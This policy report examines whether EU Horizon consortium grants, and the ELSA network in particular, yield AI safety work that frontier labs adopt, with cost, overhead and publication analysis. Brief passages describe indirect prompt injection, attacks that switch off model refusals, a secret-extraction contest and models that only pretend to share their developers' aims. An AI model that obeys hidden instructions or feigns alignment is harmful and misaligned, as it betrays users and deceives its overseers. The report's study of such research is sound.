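# Can publicly funded research consortia produce AI safety work that frontier labs adopt?

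## What a publicly funded consortium is and what counts as adoption

A publicly funded research consortium is a group of universities, institutes and companies that carries out one research project on one government grant, called a consortium grant. The partners bid together, share a work plan and sign the same grant agreement with the funder. The European Union is one of the largest funders of such projects. Its research programmes, Horizon 2020 (2014 to 2020) and Horizon Europe (2021 to 2027), support joint work in fields from health to space, and some of that money now goes to AI safety research.

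A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, make the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies decide how to train their models, which tests to run and when to release them, so a safety method from a university changes those models only if a lab adopts it. Whether consortium grants lead to adoption depends on whether the research is good, whether labs use it, and whether they use it because of the consortium's funding. Good research can go unread, and a lab may use a method that its inventors would have developed without a grant.

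### The stages of a Horizon grant

Officials choose the topics well before any researcher applies. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2021/764* (2021), the European Commission, the EU's executive, consults national governments, the European Parliament and the public, then adopts a strategic plan for up to four years. It then writes work programmes, which set out the topics open for bids, and national delegates discuss the drafts in the Programme Committee. For example, the 2025 programme included a call for new ways to assess the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI models. That topic was already in the European Commission's *Cluster 4 Digital, Industry and Space* (2024), a first draft for the committee that was ready in May 2024, a year before bidding opened. The Commission warned in the draft that any topic might still change.

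The call sets the terms that bidders on a topic must meet. Bidding on this one ran from June to October 2025, for two grants of €3 million to €4 million each, according to *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks*, a record of the call from Ideal-ist, a network of national funding advisers. The Commission wanted methods for forecasting abilities that emerge unplanned in large models, for assessing economically important or dangerous ones (such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons), and for explaining the mechanisms behind them. Bidders had to cover at least one of these areas and include social scientists. Other calls are looser, such as those for the "open topics" in the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Introduction*, where officials set the outcomes and let bidders choose the methods.

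Next, partners have to find each other. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/695* (2021) usually requires at least three independent organisations, each from a different country. At least one must be in the EU, and the others may come from associated countries, which are non-members that have joined the programme by agreement. Some partners know each other from earlier projects, and others meet at brokerage events or on matchmaking sites. On one site, the Universidad Politecnica de Valencia (2025) advertised for partners on the assessment topic with much of the project already planned, including pilots in healthcare, finance and education.

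Organisations from other countries can normally join at their own expense. For the assessment topic, however, the Commission used a clause on strategic interests and security to admit only organisations from the EU and eight other countries, including the United Kingdom and Canada but not the United States. A company in an eligible country with a parent in an ineligible one needed a guarantee approved by both the Commission and the host government. Google DeepMind, a London company with an American owner, would have needed such a guarantee. OpenAI and Anthropic could have joined only through a subsidiary in an eligible country, which would also have needed one.

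A full bid runs to 40 pages, or 45 where the Commission pays a fixed lump sum, under the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 15. General Annexes*. At least three outside experts read each bid. They score it individually and then agree on a common score, and a panel settles the final marks, according to Western Balkans Info Hub's *How to become an evaluator for HE* (2025). Excellence, impact and quality of implementation carry up to five points each, and a bid needs at least three on every criterion and ten in total to pass the threshold. The score needed to win funding can be much higher. On the assessment topic, 20 of the 28 bids passed the threshold, but the budget covered two, and the cut-off was 14.5 out of 15.

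The winners go through legal and financial checks and then sign the grant agreement. EU law normally caps the time from the bid deadline to signing, called the time to grant, at eight months. Once they have signed, if one partner fails to do its share of the research, the others must normally do it for no extra money.

From then on the project follows a work plan divided into work packages, each led by one partner. Lancaster University's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* describes a work package on explainable deep learning in ELSA, a European network on safe and secure AI. Lancaster leads the package with teams from four other organisations. Work packages end in deliverables, which are the reports, datasets or software that the partners promised by a certain date. The partners also report periodically on their progress and spending, and the Commission can suspend or end a project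 that misses its milestones. The project's output is everything it produces, including papers, benchmarks (standard tests) and trained people.

The assessment projects stop short of a finished product by design, and someone else has to develop one from their results. The Commission grades the maturity of a technology on a scale of nine readiness levels. It expected the projects to start at level two, a formulated concept, and to finish at level five, a technology that works in a realistic setting.

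### What the funder wants

The EU's legislators created Horizon Europe to strengthen European science and industry through work that member states could not do as well alone. Their more specific aims include good research, training and mobility for researchers, links between countries, wider participation by countries with weaker research systems, and uptake in European industry, especially by small firms, but they do not include use by American companies.

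The calls on AI mostly take the same approach. *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, a 2021 European Commission call that included a network on safe and secure AI, justified the spending by "open strategic autonomy" and the need to bring scattered research groups together. It asked the network to spread knowledge to "all the AI-labs in Europe". The 2025 assessment call is an exception, because one of its expected outcomes is that providers of general-purpose models use the results. Another is help for the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the EU's AI Act against those providers.

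More recent calls put more emphasis on building European capacity. The European Commission's *Apply AI*, a 2026 call for a network of research institutes, starts from "technological sovereignty". Officials may object to a transfer or exclusive licence of results for up to four years after the project ends. A call that opened on 17 November 2026 offers €44 million to a single project that would train a European frontier model and study its safety. Its text, in Ideal-ist's *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, covers problems that frontier labs also work on, such as models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. The companies it suggests links with are European.

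These aims shape the bids because experts score impact by how credibly a bid leads to the outcomes in the work programme. Where those outcomes don't include use by frontier labs, promising it earns few marks. Bidders who plan to exploit their results mainly outside Europe must explain how that serves the EU, but they must also publish their papers with open access and generally make their data open. An American lab can therefore read a paper and copy its method without asking anyone, but the partners have little reason to persuade it to do so.

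A consortium can therefore do everything its funder asked without affecting any frontier lab. For the purposes of this report, that would be a poor result.

### AI safety and "trustworthy AI"

AI safety work, in the sense that matters for frontier models, covers five activities:

- alignment training, which shapes a model so that it does what its developers intend
- evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave
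- robustness, the ability to withstand inputs that someone has designed to make the model misbehave
- interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model
- monitoring, which means watching a model in use for signs of trouble

EU documents more often use the term "trustworthy AI", which is much broader than "AI safety". A Commission expert group defined it as AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023) includes privacy, the rule of law and human oversight under that definition, alongside technical robustness, with applications from self-driving cars to document processing. Both fields include robustness and interpretability. But trustworthy AI also includes work that a frontier lab may never need, such as a technique that lets hospitals train a diagnostic model together without pooling patient records. Counting all such work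 as AI safety would overstate both Europe's output and the labs' indifference to it.

### Four levels of adoption

Adoption means that a frontier lab uses a consortium's work, and there are degrees of it. In a hypothetical project, universities in Delft and Bologna and a software firm in Tallinn win a consortium grant to study indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI system that reads it obeys them. The partners publish a test of 1,000 emails containing hidden instructions, and a training method that teaches models to ignore such instructions.

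| Level | What a lab does with the project's work | Where outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citing | Its researchers mention the paper in one of their own | The list of references |
| 2. Testing | It runs the 1,000 emails on a new model | The system card, in which a lab reports how it tested a model and what safeguards it has |
| 3. Building in | It trains the model with the method, or builds a mail filter on it | A technical paper, if the lab publishes one |
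| 4. Deciding | It withholds the model's access to email until the failure rate falls below a set limit | A safety policy or system card that ties the decision to the test |

A lab need not go through these levels in order. For example, engineers may train a model on the emails without ever citing the paper. Public records are also more likely to miss the deeper uses, because citations are public while training methods are often trade secrets. A lab may therefore have used the work even if its system card doesn't mention it.

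A lab that runs the emails, publishes the score and releases the model as planned has reached level two, testing, however prominently it displays the score. Level four, deciding, requires some sign that a worse score would have changed what the lab did.

### Additionality

Even level four leaves open what the grant had to do with it. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the funding:

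*additionality = the result with the grant − the result without it*

Suppose the lab holds back email access because of the test. If the Delft group already had national money for the same test and would have published it in the same month, the consortium grant added nothing. If the test would otherwise have come out a year later and only in English, the grant made it available a year earlier and in more languages. The EU's legislators raised a related concern in the 2021 Council decision, writing that Horizon projects should address gaps in investment "without duplicating or crowding out private financing".

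A citation shows that somebody found the work worth mentioning, but not who made the work possible. Paper counts don't show this either. Researchers thank all their funders, so three grants can each claim the same paper, and the groups that win grants would often have published a good deal anyway. The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of Horizon 2020* (2024) distinguishes correlation from cause in its glossary and describes the remedy, which is to compare those who received funding with a suitable control group.

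Bids that narrowly missed funding are one natural control group. On the assessment topic, seven bids scored 14 or more and two received funding, leaving five of almost the same quality. Five is far too few to measure something as rare as adoption by a frontier lab, and some of those teams will have found money elsewhere. For most AI safety projects, the best available evidence is likely to be a reconstruction of who paid for what, and when.

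The meaning of "without the grant" depends on the decision a government faces. A government deciding whether to fund AI safety at all should compare the grant with no money. If it has already decided to spend the money, the better comparison is with the same sum in another form, such as single-team grants, each of which goes to one research group with its own plan. A consortium grant could be clearly better than no funding but no better than the same money spent another way.

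### The arguments for and against

Supporters of public consortia argue that they are more independent than labs. A lab that evaluates its own model has a commercial interest in the result. Publicly funded researchers have less of one, though a consortium with industrial partners is not free of such interests. Supporters also point to openness, since every developer can use what a project learns, although the rules let a partner object to publication that would significantly harm its legitimate interests. A third argument is scale, which the Commission made in 2021 when it blamed "fragmented and duplicated efforts" for holding European AI research back. This argument holds only if the partners do something together that none could do alone, rather than dividing the money and working separately.

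The economic argument for public funding is that companies underfund safety research because they bear its full cost while rivals and the public share the benefit. This argument is sound in general, but labs also pay for a good deal of safety research, so it supports public money only for work they would not otherwise do.

Critics first object that the process is slow. Officials choose a topic, researchers spend months on bids, and the models may have changed before work begins. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* reports that experts the Commission consulted on frontier AI agreed that public action has to match the technology's speed and scale. Critics also object to the overhead. Partners bear a coordination cost, which is the time and money they spend on working together instead of on research, and every bidder bears an application cost whether it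 wins or loses.

The last objection is distance from the models. Most academics study models that they can download, or query the labs' systems from outside, and they cannot train anything comparable themselves. In its *Centre for Future Generations' Frontier AI Initiative*

 paper, the Brussels think tank of that name argues, from estimates by the research group Epoch AI, that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. The Commission's €44 million call is a small fraction of that. How much the distance matters depends on the method. A set of booby-trapped emails works on any model that can read them, while a new way of training may behave quite differently on a model a hundred times larger, and only the lab can find out.

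## What a consortium costs in time and money

Slowness and overhead are the easiest of the critics' objections to check against official figures. The 2025 call for ways to assess general-purpose AI models is a useful case because much of its history is public.

### From the draft to the first results

A group of more than 300 officials guides the drafting of Horizon topics, according to the European Commission. The main work programme for 2023 and 2024 ran to 3,297 pages. The programme with the AI assessment topic was adopted in May 2025, a year after the first draft, according to the Commission's *Annual Report on Research and Technological Development Activities of the European Union* (2026).

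The table lists the call's dates alongside some of the models that frontier labs released over the same period. The signing date is an estimate based on a wait of 244 days after the deadline, the average for this part of Horizon in the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the Horizon Europe Framework Programme for Research and Innovation* (2025).

| Date | The call | Some frontier models released |
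|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials finish a first draft | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| June 2024 to May 2025 | Officials and national delegates revise the draft, and the Commission adopts it | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), OpenAI's o1-preview (September) and o3 (April), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May) |
| June to October 2025 | Consortia write their bids | OpenAI's GPT-5 (August), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) |
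| October 2025 to about June 2026 | Experts score the bids, and the winners prepare and sign their grant agreements | Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (both November) |

The topic was 17 months old when bidding closed. In that time OpenAI had moved from GPT-4o, which answers straight away, to models such as o1 and o3, which reason at length first. A test designed around the older kind of model could easily miss what the newer kind can do.

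The age of the topic probably did little harm, though, because the Commission had described the problems broadly and they were still open in 2025. Bidders wrote their plans that summer and could take account of everything released by then. The wait after the deadline is more damaging, because the partners have committed to a plan but have no money to carry it out.

First results take longer still. If the winners signed in June 2026 and needed six months to a year to write a first paper, it would come out between December 2026 and June 2027, 14 to 20 months after the bid and roughly three years after the draft. The six months to a year is an assumption, and a team building on earlier work could be quicker.

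Figures for the whole programme also suggest a slow start. By January 2026, five years into Horizon Europe, the Commission had signed 19,456 grants, and projects had reported 18,478 peer-reviewed publications, slightly less than one per grant. The true number of papers is certainly higher, because the count relies mainly on periodic reports and only 40% of projects had completed one. AI researchers also usually post their papers online well before peer review.

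A consortium can change its plans after signing the agreement, as ELSA did during its grant. But amending the agreement itself means more paperwork for the coordinator, the partner that runs the project and deals with the Commission.

### Time to grant

Across Horizon Europe, the average time to grant was 240 days in January 2025, excluding the European Research Council, which funds individual researchers and has its own targets. The legal limit is eight months, or 245 days, and 77% of grants met it. In Pillar II, the part of the programme that funds most large consortia, the average was 244 days and 87% of grants were on time. The Commission's 2017 interim evaluation of Horizon 2020 reported an average of 192 days.

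The delay comes mainly from preparing and signing the agreement, which took an average of 125 days for Pillar II projects against a target of 92. Bidders heard their results after 108 days on average, well inside the target of 153. The two published averages do not quite add up to the total. Hiring more experts to read bids would therefore save less time than simplifying the legal and financial checks that follow.

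In a survey for the evaluation, 67% of grant holders said that the time up to signing was adequate. But one grant holder in Cluster 4, the part of Pillar II that covers digital technology, industry and space, complained that "the context and even the technologies can change a lot" between applying in November and starting the following October. In AI safety, both usually change a lot within a year.

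Time to grant also leaves out the months partners spend finding each other and writing the bid. Some other funders decide much faster, though the ERC usually takes about a year.

### The odds of winning

The European Commission put the success rate for eligible bids at 16.4% in January 2025, compared with 12% for Horizon 2020 as a whole and 11.6% in the 2017 evaluation. In January 2026 the Commission put the rate for all bids since 2021 at 14%, down from the 15.3% it now gives for a year earlier. Because these rates are cumulative, bids judged during 2025 must have done worse than 14%, and the published totals imply that about one in eight or nine succeeded.

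Cluster 4, which includes the AI assessment call, has a higher success rate, with 19% of bids funded, but the rate for the assessment call itself was only 7%.

Across the programme, about 70% of the bids that passed the quality threshold received no funding. On the assessment topic, 18 of the 20 passing bids were unfunded. The Commission would have needed another €118.5 billion to fund every bid that passed between 2021 and 2025, about twice what it had set aside for the winners.

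### The cost of a bid

For its 2025 evaluation, the Commission asked applicants how many working days their organisation had spent on a proposal, and more than 17,000 answered questions about the effort. The median coordinator spent 36 to 45 days, and the median partner 16 to 25. The median for coordinators rose to 46 to 55 days in consortia of 15 to 30 partners and 56 to 65 days in larger ones.

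From these answers the European Commission estimated that an average proposal costs €21,000 to €32,000. That average includes researchers who apply alone, so it is too low for a consortium. If a coordinator and eight partners each spend the median time, their bid takes 164 to 245 days of work. The Commission's work on lump sums values research staff at €5,500 a month. At that rate, and assuming 18 working days a month, the bid costs about €50,000 to €75,000.

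About a quarter of Pillar II applicants also paid consultants, and the median fee for a consortium's proposal was €7,500. Some consultants charge a second fee if the bid wins, and a few applicants reported fees of 3% to 7% of the project budget. On a €3.5 million project, even 3% would be €105,000, more than the whole bid would normally cost to write.

About 60% of applicants thought the effort of applying was reasonable for the complexity of their project, but only 34% thought it was reasonable given their chance of winning, and about 40% thought it wasn't. One Cluster 4 applicant had decided to stop applying. If the best AI safety groups have easier ways to raise money, they are the most likely to stop too, which would leave the Commission with weaker applicants. The evaluation has no data on whether this is happening.

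### The cost of administration

The older figure that people still quote is a cost of about €277,000 for the administrative tasks of a typical three-year project with a coordinator, eight partners and a €3 million grant. It comes from a survey of FP7, the programme before Horizon 2020. The European Commission ran the survey in February and March 2011 and summarised it in its *Impact Assessment* (2011) for Horizon 2020.

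The figure of about €277,000 includes €75,000 for writing the proposal, €36,000 for negotiating the grant agreement and €166,000 for managing the project and reporting on it. The proposal cost includes time spent on scientific content, which is closer to research than to administration. The total is about 9% of a €3 million grant, but the project in the detailed costing has a grant of €2.4 million, which raises the share to nearly 12%. The estimate is also rough, because only 5.5% of those invited to take the survey replied and the wages date from 2011.

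The 2025 evaluation used a simpler question, in which grant holders gave the percentage of their project's budget that went on administrative tasks. The median answer was 6% to 10% overall and 11% to 15% for coordinators. Among universities, 11% put the share above 20%. The Commission estimated that projects signed so far would spend between €4.7 billion and €6.5 billion on administration over their lifetimes, or 9% to 12% of their total cost.

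It is harder to say how much of this comes from working as a consortium. In 2025 the median was in the same 6% to 10% bracket for organisations working alone and for consortia of more than 30. But in the 2011 survey, an ERC grant cost a single team €36,000, about 2% of the grant, compared with nearly 12% for the nine-partner project.

The difference in method may explain some of this. Respondents to the 2011 survey had to report working days spent on particular tasks, leaving out management that any research project would need. Respondents in 2025 chose from wide brackets, and the question made no such distinction, as the Commission admits. A consortium probably costs more to administer than a single team, but neither survey shows how much more.

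### The overhead on one grant

To compare forms of funding, it helps to add the cost of running a project to the cost of all the bids behind it:

*overhead share = (A + c / s) / G*

Here A is the cost of administration after the bid, c is the cost of one proposal, s is the success rate and G is the grant. Dividing c by s includes the cost of failed proposals, which society also pays for. If one proposal in five succeeds, applicants write five for every grant.

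| Input for the AI assessment call | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Grant (G) | €3.5 million | Sourced: the middle of the call's range of €3 million to €4 million |
| Administration (A) | €280,000 | Part assumed: 8% of the grant, the middle of the 6% to 10% bracket that was the median answer in the 2025 evaluation |
| One proposal (c) | €60,000 | Part assumed: surveyed working days and the Commission's staff cost, for a consortium of nine |
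| Success rate (s) | 1 in 14 | Sourced: two winners from 28 bids |

This gives (€280,000 + €60,000 × 14) / €3,500,000, or 32%. The lowest values for administration and proposals would give 26%, and the highest 40%. The cost of writing bids makes up three-quarters of the 32%. Together, the 28 consortia probably spent about €1.7 million competing for about €7 million.

Only the administrative part of the overhead share comes out of the grant. Applicants prepare their proposals mostly with university money and in researchers' spare time. A losing bid can still be useful, since some teams submit it again elsewhere and some meet people they later work with. The formula also leaves out the Commission's own costs, which add about €6 for every €100 it commits to projects.

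The €277,000 in the 2011 figures includes €75,000 for the winning proposal, which the formula already counts separately. Subtracting it leaves €202,000 for A. With a grant of €2.4 million and the success rate of about one in five that the European Commission gave at the time, the overhead is 24%. Without the subtraction, it would be 27%.

The success rate affects overhead more than anything else in the formula. At Horizon Europe's overall rate of 14%, the same nine-partner consortium would have an overhead of 20% instead of 32%. A single team applying for an average ERC grant of €1.8 million has the same 14% chance. If its bid takes about 40 days, the median for single applicants, and it also spends 8% on administration, its overhead is about 13%. So a consortium has a higher overhead than a single team, but much of the 32% comes from applying to a very popular call that funds only two projects.

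### The cost of working together

The formula covers paperwork but leaves out most of the time that researchers spend on coordination, such as agreeing on methods, waiting for each other's data and combining their work. Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler, who study how groups collaborate, looked for the effects of these coordination demands in projects funded by the US National Science Foundation.

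*Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005) surveyed 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation had supported through one programme in 1998 and 1999. Researchers reported how they had coordinated their work and what it had produced, including new knowledge, tools, training for students and outreach. Projects with lead researchers at more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes. Projects that spanned more disciplines did as well as the others, so the difficulty seems to have come mainly from working across institutions.

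Their second study, *Coordination Costs and Project Outcomes in Multi-University Collaborations* (2007), covered 491 projects and found the same pattern. Projects with more universities most needed to divide up tasks clearly and share what they had learned, but they did less of both. In the statistical analysis, this weaker coordination accounted for their weaker results.

In the first study, meeting in person somewhat reduced the penalty for having many universities. In a 2008 paper, Cummings and Kiesler found that researchers who had worked together before had less trouble with distance and differences between fields. These findings favour small consortia of people who already know each other. Horizon's average consortium has instead grown, from 12 partners under Horizon 2020 to 16 in Pillar II.

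These are correlations, and selection could distort them in either direction. Researchers may form large groups for harder problems, which would make the groups look worse than they are. Or reviewers may have demanded more of large groups before funding them, in which case the true penalty is bigger than the measured one. All the projects had won grants, so the studies can't show what the same people would have done with separate grants. The researchers also judged their own results, and a researcher in a six-university project may not know everything the other five universities produced.

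The projects are also old, and shared code repositories and video calls have since made it much easier to work at a distance, particularly in AI, where a partner can run a colleague's test within minutes of receiving it. These tools help less with disagreements about what to test or who leads. The penalty is probably smaller today for a group building one benchmark than for a network with a dozen separate work packages, but neither study tested this.

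### Lump sums, shorter forms and two-stage calls

The Commission's main answer to complaints about paperwork is the lump-sum grant. Under an ordinary grant, partners report what they spent and the Commission reimburses them. Under a lump-sum grant, the two sides agree on a price for each work package in advance, and the Commission pays it when the partners have done the work, without requiring them to send in accounts.

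Lump-sum funding saves a typical partner six to eight working days per reporting period, according to two European Commission surveys from 2024. A project with eight partners and two reporting periods would therefore save 96 to 128 days. The Commission estimated savings of 1.6% to 2.1% of the money awarded across all lump-sum grants signed by January 2025, including the cost of audit certificates that partners no longer need. For the assessment call, that would reduce overhead from 32% to about 30%.

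In a survey of almost 2,900 lump-sum applicants and grant holders, 65% said the system meant less administration, and 70% said it allowed a better focus on the project's content. But a fifth of those asked in 2024 were still doing all the financial tasks that the new rules had made unnecessary. Some did so because of internal rules, and others because most of their grants were still ordinary ones.

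Universities and research centres object that lump-sum grants shift administrative work from the project to the application, because applicants must submit a detailed budget. The Commission has found little sign of this so far. In its survey of lump-sum grant holders, 45% reported no increase in writing time and 17% reported a large one, though there were only 98 respondents, all of whom had won funding. Universities and research centres also worry that partners will lose money if one of them fails to deliver. In the projects that have finished, the Commission has cut less than 1% of the grant money.

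The remaining objection matters most for AI safety. Several research organisations complained that lump sums encourage artificial work plans, with many small packages, isolated responsibilities and cumbersome amendments. Most grant holders were satisfied with theirs. But a team paid for finishing a package it described two years earlier has a reason to finish it, even if newer models have made the question less interesting. Ordinary grants also tie partners to a plan, but less tightly.

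In 2025 the Commission cut the number of topics, shortened their descriptions and asked for less information in proposals. The available surveys were done too early to show the effect of these changes. Of applicants surveyed in 2023, 31% agreed that applying had become simpler since Horizon 2020, 18% disagreed and most of the rest had no strong view.

A shorter application form may save less time than it seems to. If each proposal takes a fifth less time to write but a quarter more consortia apply, the total time spent stays the same and each bidder's chances get worse. Bidders may also spend the time they save on polishing. Coordinators of winning bids typically spend longer on them than losers do, which the Commission takes as a hint that effort improves a bid's chances. It may also mean that everyone has to work harder to keep the same chance.

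Two-stage calls save more than lump sums because everyone submits a short outline and only the best are invited to write a full proposal. In the 2011 survey, the first stage took about 40% of the total time. If the 28 assessment consortia had written outlines and six had gone on to the second stage, the total cost of bidding would have fallen from about €1.7 million to €0.9 million, and the overhead from 32% to 21%. This saving is at least five times the saving from lump sums.

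Two-stage calls delay funding, and the experts who discussed the survey in 2011 thought them less suitable where money has to arrive quickly. Official statistics understate the delay because the Commission measures time to grant from the second deadline, which leaves out the first stage. The latest work programmes use two stages for only 29 topics. For AI safety, two-stage calls would save more money than any other reform, but they would also lengthen the slowest part of the process.

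### Whether cooperation repays its cost

The Commission argues more broadly that the benefits far outweigh the costs. In its 2025 evaluation, it estimates that each euro spent on Horizon Europe, including what applicants spend on bids, will add at least five euros to GDP by 2045. One economic model gave a ratio of about 4.6 and another about 6.2. Science|Business' *Commission touts Horizon Europe’s economic impact in interim evaluation* reported a higher figure from the Commission, that every euro could generate up to €11.

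The Commission forecast these ratios when only 6.5% of Horizon Europe projects had closed, and its models rely on an assumed link between research spending and growth, not an observed one. It warns against treating the results as an exact measure of the programme's impact. It also had to revise a similar estimate for Horizon 2020 after the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of its evaluations, rejected the first version in June 2023. The Commission added a ratio of five to one, counted gains up to 2040 instead of 2030 and switched to a more cautious model. The Board approved the new version that October but asked for a better explanation of the assumptions behind the ratio.

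Better evidence comes from comparing companies that won their first Horizon 2020 grant with companies whose good bids missed out. Over the following years, the winners increased employment by about 20% and revenue by about 30% relative to the others. Because the comparison has a proper control group, it supports the claim that grants help companies grow. But revenue growth is a poor guide to whether a lab will adopt a safety method.

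None of these figures separates the value of cooperation from the value of the money. The GDP models cover the whole programme, including ERC grants to single teams. To show that cooperation adds value, the Commission would have to compare consortia with similar researchers who received the same sum in separate grants.

The overhead figures show how much more productive a consortium would have to be than a single team. At the same 14% success rate, a single team gets about 88 cents of research from every euro that society spends, after administration and the cost of failed bids. A nine-partner consortium gets about 82 cents, so it would have to produce around 7% more with each euro of research to break even. On the assessment call, where bids are much less likely to succeed, it would have to produce about 18% more than a single team bidding at the 14% rate.

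Neither hurdle is very high, although the coordination problems that Cummings and Kiesler describe would raise both. A consortium could clear them with work that needs many partners, such as testing whether a model's safeguards hold in twenty languages, with native speakers writing the attacks.

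## What European AI safety consortia have produced

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, has the longest record of AI safety research of any European consortium. It ran from September 2022 to August 2026, after the Commission extended it by a year. The EU has funded nine such networks of AI researchers, and ELSA is the only one with safety in its name.

### ELSA's members, money and plan

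ELSA had 26 founding members. Most are universities and research institutes, such as Oxford, ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Society. Six are companies, including the chip maker NVIDIA and Valeo.ai, the research arm of a French car-parts manufacturer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are not members. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, coordinated the network, which grew out of ELLIS, an association of European machine-learning researchers.

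The EU contributed about €7.5 million to ELSA, and the United Kingdom and Switzerland another €2.5 million, according to ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022). Split evenly among the members over the original three years, the €10 million comes to about €128,000 a year each, which would pay for two researchers at the Commission's rate for research staff and nothing else. The EU's grants to all nine networks totaled about €90 million, based on figures in the European Court of Auditors' *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), so ELSA received about 8%.

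There were three research programmes. The technical robustness and safety programme tested whether attackers could fool a model. It also developed certificates, mathematical proofs that changing an input by less than a set amount will not alter the model's answer. The privacy programme worked on ways for organisations to train a model together without sharing their data. The human agency and oversight programme covered topics from models whose workings people can follow to the law on automated decisions.

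ELSA researchers applied these ideas to health, autonomous driving, robotics, cybersecurity, multimedia and document intelligence (software that reads forms and invoices). In robotics, they wanted a robot doing kitchen tasks to keep a safe distance from people and move slowly near them. In multimedia, they wanted to detect deepfakes.

### ELSA's own figures

By August 2025 ELSA had produced more than 270 publications, according to its second progress report to the Commission. It had also organised or supported 35 events and added 14 members. Its benchmark platform, which opened in June 2023, lets anyone download data for the six use cases and submit results. ELSA held one competition in its first 18 months and 11 in the next 18. In a 2024 contest linked to the network, teams tried to extract a secret from chatbots that other teams had set up to protect it.

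Sources differ on how many papers ELSA has produced. CISPA's June 2025 announcement, *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* (Engel, 2025), gives a total of more than 220. An undated presentation called *ELSA*, by Plamen Angelov of Lancaster University, who led the oversight programme, gives more than 200, with 80% of them at leading journals and conferences. Angelov's figure may be older, since his slides describe two documents as still due for an update in 2025. ELSA's publication list on CORDIS, the Commission's public database of research projects, has 277 entries. Five are duplicates, and the remaining 272 include a doctoral thesis, a set of training data and a software repository.

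The start-up numbers are easier to reconcile. ELSA chose six companies from 81 applicants in its first funding round, according to its first progress report, but only five took part in the programme, according to CISPA's *Successful second ELSA General Assembly in Bowness-on-Windermere* (2024). ELSA chose seven in a second round, according to Computer&Automation's *Winners of ELSA's second Industry Call announced*. If one of the first six dropped out, the two rounds total twelve, the number Engel reports. Each company received €60,000, for a total of €720,000.

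Angelov also counted more than 60 software packages and tools. His slides give two figures for doctoral applications on ELSA's topics. One is more than 300, and the other is over a third of the programme's 1,500 applicants, which would be more than 500. The two figures may cover different years. Neither shows how many researchers ELSA trained, because both count applicants and the programme belongs jointly to ELLIS.

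ELSA members also gave policy advice. They produced an expert study for the code of practice on labelling AI-generated content under Article 50 of the AI Act. They also spoke at AI Office workshops on testing general-purpose models, including on a panel about losing control of AI systems. This advice could affect frontier labs even if they never read an ELSA paper, because the AI Office supervises them.

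Some of the 272 publications did not result from the grant. At least eleven were online as preprints before ELSA started, dated from February 2021 to July 2022, and two of those had also appeared at conferences in summer 2022. The grant may have paid for revisions or travel, but the research would have existed without it. Many later papers must also have begun under other grants, because €10 million comes to about €37,000 per publication, which pays for less than seven months of one researcher's time.

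### What the papers are about

The table groups 20 entries from the CORDIS list by subject, based mainly on their titles. The sample consists of every fourteenth entry, starting with the seventh.

| Subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Images, video and scanned documents | 7 | Detecting floods in satellite images |
| Language models, agents and the architectures behind them | 4 | Testing whether code-writing models produce insecure code |
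| Robustness of neural networks in general | 3 | Training networks so that certificates are easier to prove |
| Privacy and synthetic data | 2 | Estimating statistical models without exposing individuals |
| Mathematical optimisation | 2 | Learning from feedback that arrives late |
| Speech | 1 | Translating online meetings in a clone of the speaker's voice |
| Law and public administration | 1 | A reply to critics of a paper on algorithms in government |

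One of the seven image papers is about spotting unfamiliar objects, a problem in autonomous driving. Another is about working out where astronauts pointed their cameras when they photographed the Earth. None of the 20 papers covers malware or health, though the full list has five with "malware" in the title and about six on medical subjects.

A sample of 20 is small, but the full list looks similar. About 40 of the 272 publications, or 15%, are about language models or agents, and many of these have little to do with safety. Of the four in the sample, only the test of code-writing models is about safety. Two of the others describe designs for handling longer texts or tracking changing information, and one uses language models to control swarms of robots. About 15 publications in the full list address the safety or security of language models and agents, including one on how attackers can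 switch off a model's refusals and another on detecting when a model has drifted from its task.

A paper can be more useful to a lab than its title suggests. Work on why attacks against image classifiers fail can help determine whether a defence is strong or the test was weak, and the same problem arises with chatbots. Certificates probably transfer less well, because such proofs become much harder as networks grow. The privacy researchers ran into a similar limit. In 2023 ELSA wrote that training very large models from scratch with formal privacy guarantees had "so far proven impossible" at acceptable accuracy, though the method worked for adapting a finished model to a small set of sensitive data.

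About 15 of ELSA's 270 publications on safe and secure AI are research for frontier models, so the total is a poor measure of ELSA's work in that area. This mix is reasonable for a network on trustworthy AI, and ELSA never promised to work mainly on chatbots.

### The turn towards foundation models

ELSA's stated objective, still listed on CORDIS, does not mention language models. The project began less than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

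Some members reacted quickly. Researchers at CISPA had a paper on indirect prompt injection online by February 2023. That August, ELSA devoted a chapter of its research agenda to language models, warning that they cannot reliably tell instructions from data, a problem that had long made software insecure. In a separate chapter, ELSA reviewed possible defences, from filters to a second model acting as a supervisor, and found none that looked foolproof.

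The formal programme followed more slowly. By February 2024 the privacy group had added foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) as an "additional" theme. By August 2025 it was focusing on them "significantly", and the robustness group was also studying attacks on language models. Angelov said in 2024 that the wider use of such models, or at least its timing, was "not entirely foreseeable when ELSA was conceived".

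ELSA could change course because its plan left a lot open. None of the 20 deliverables listed on CORDIS mentions language models in its title or description, but several would fit almost any good research in the field, such as "new methods for interpretable-by-design deep learning" or papers with accompanying code. The use cases were more specific. The partners had promised six datasets and regular reports on each case, and they kept all six cases to the end.

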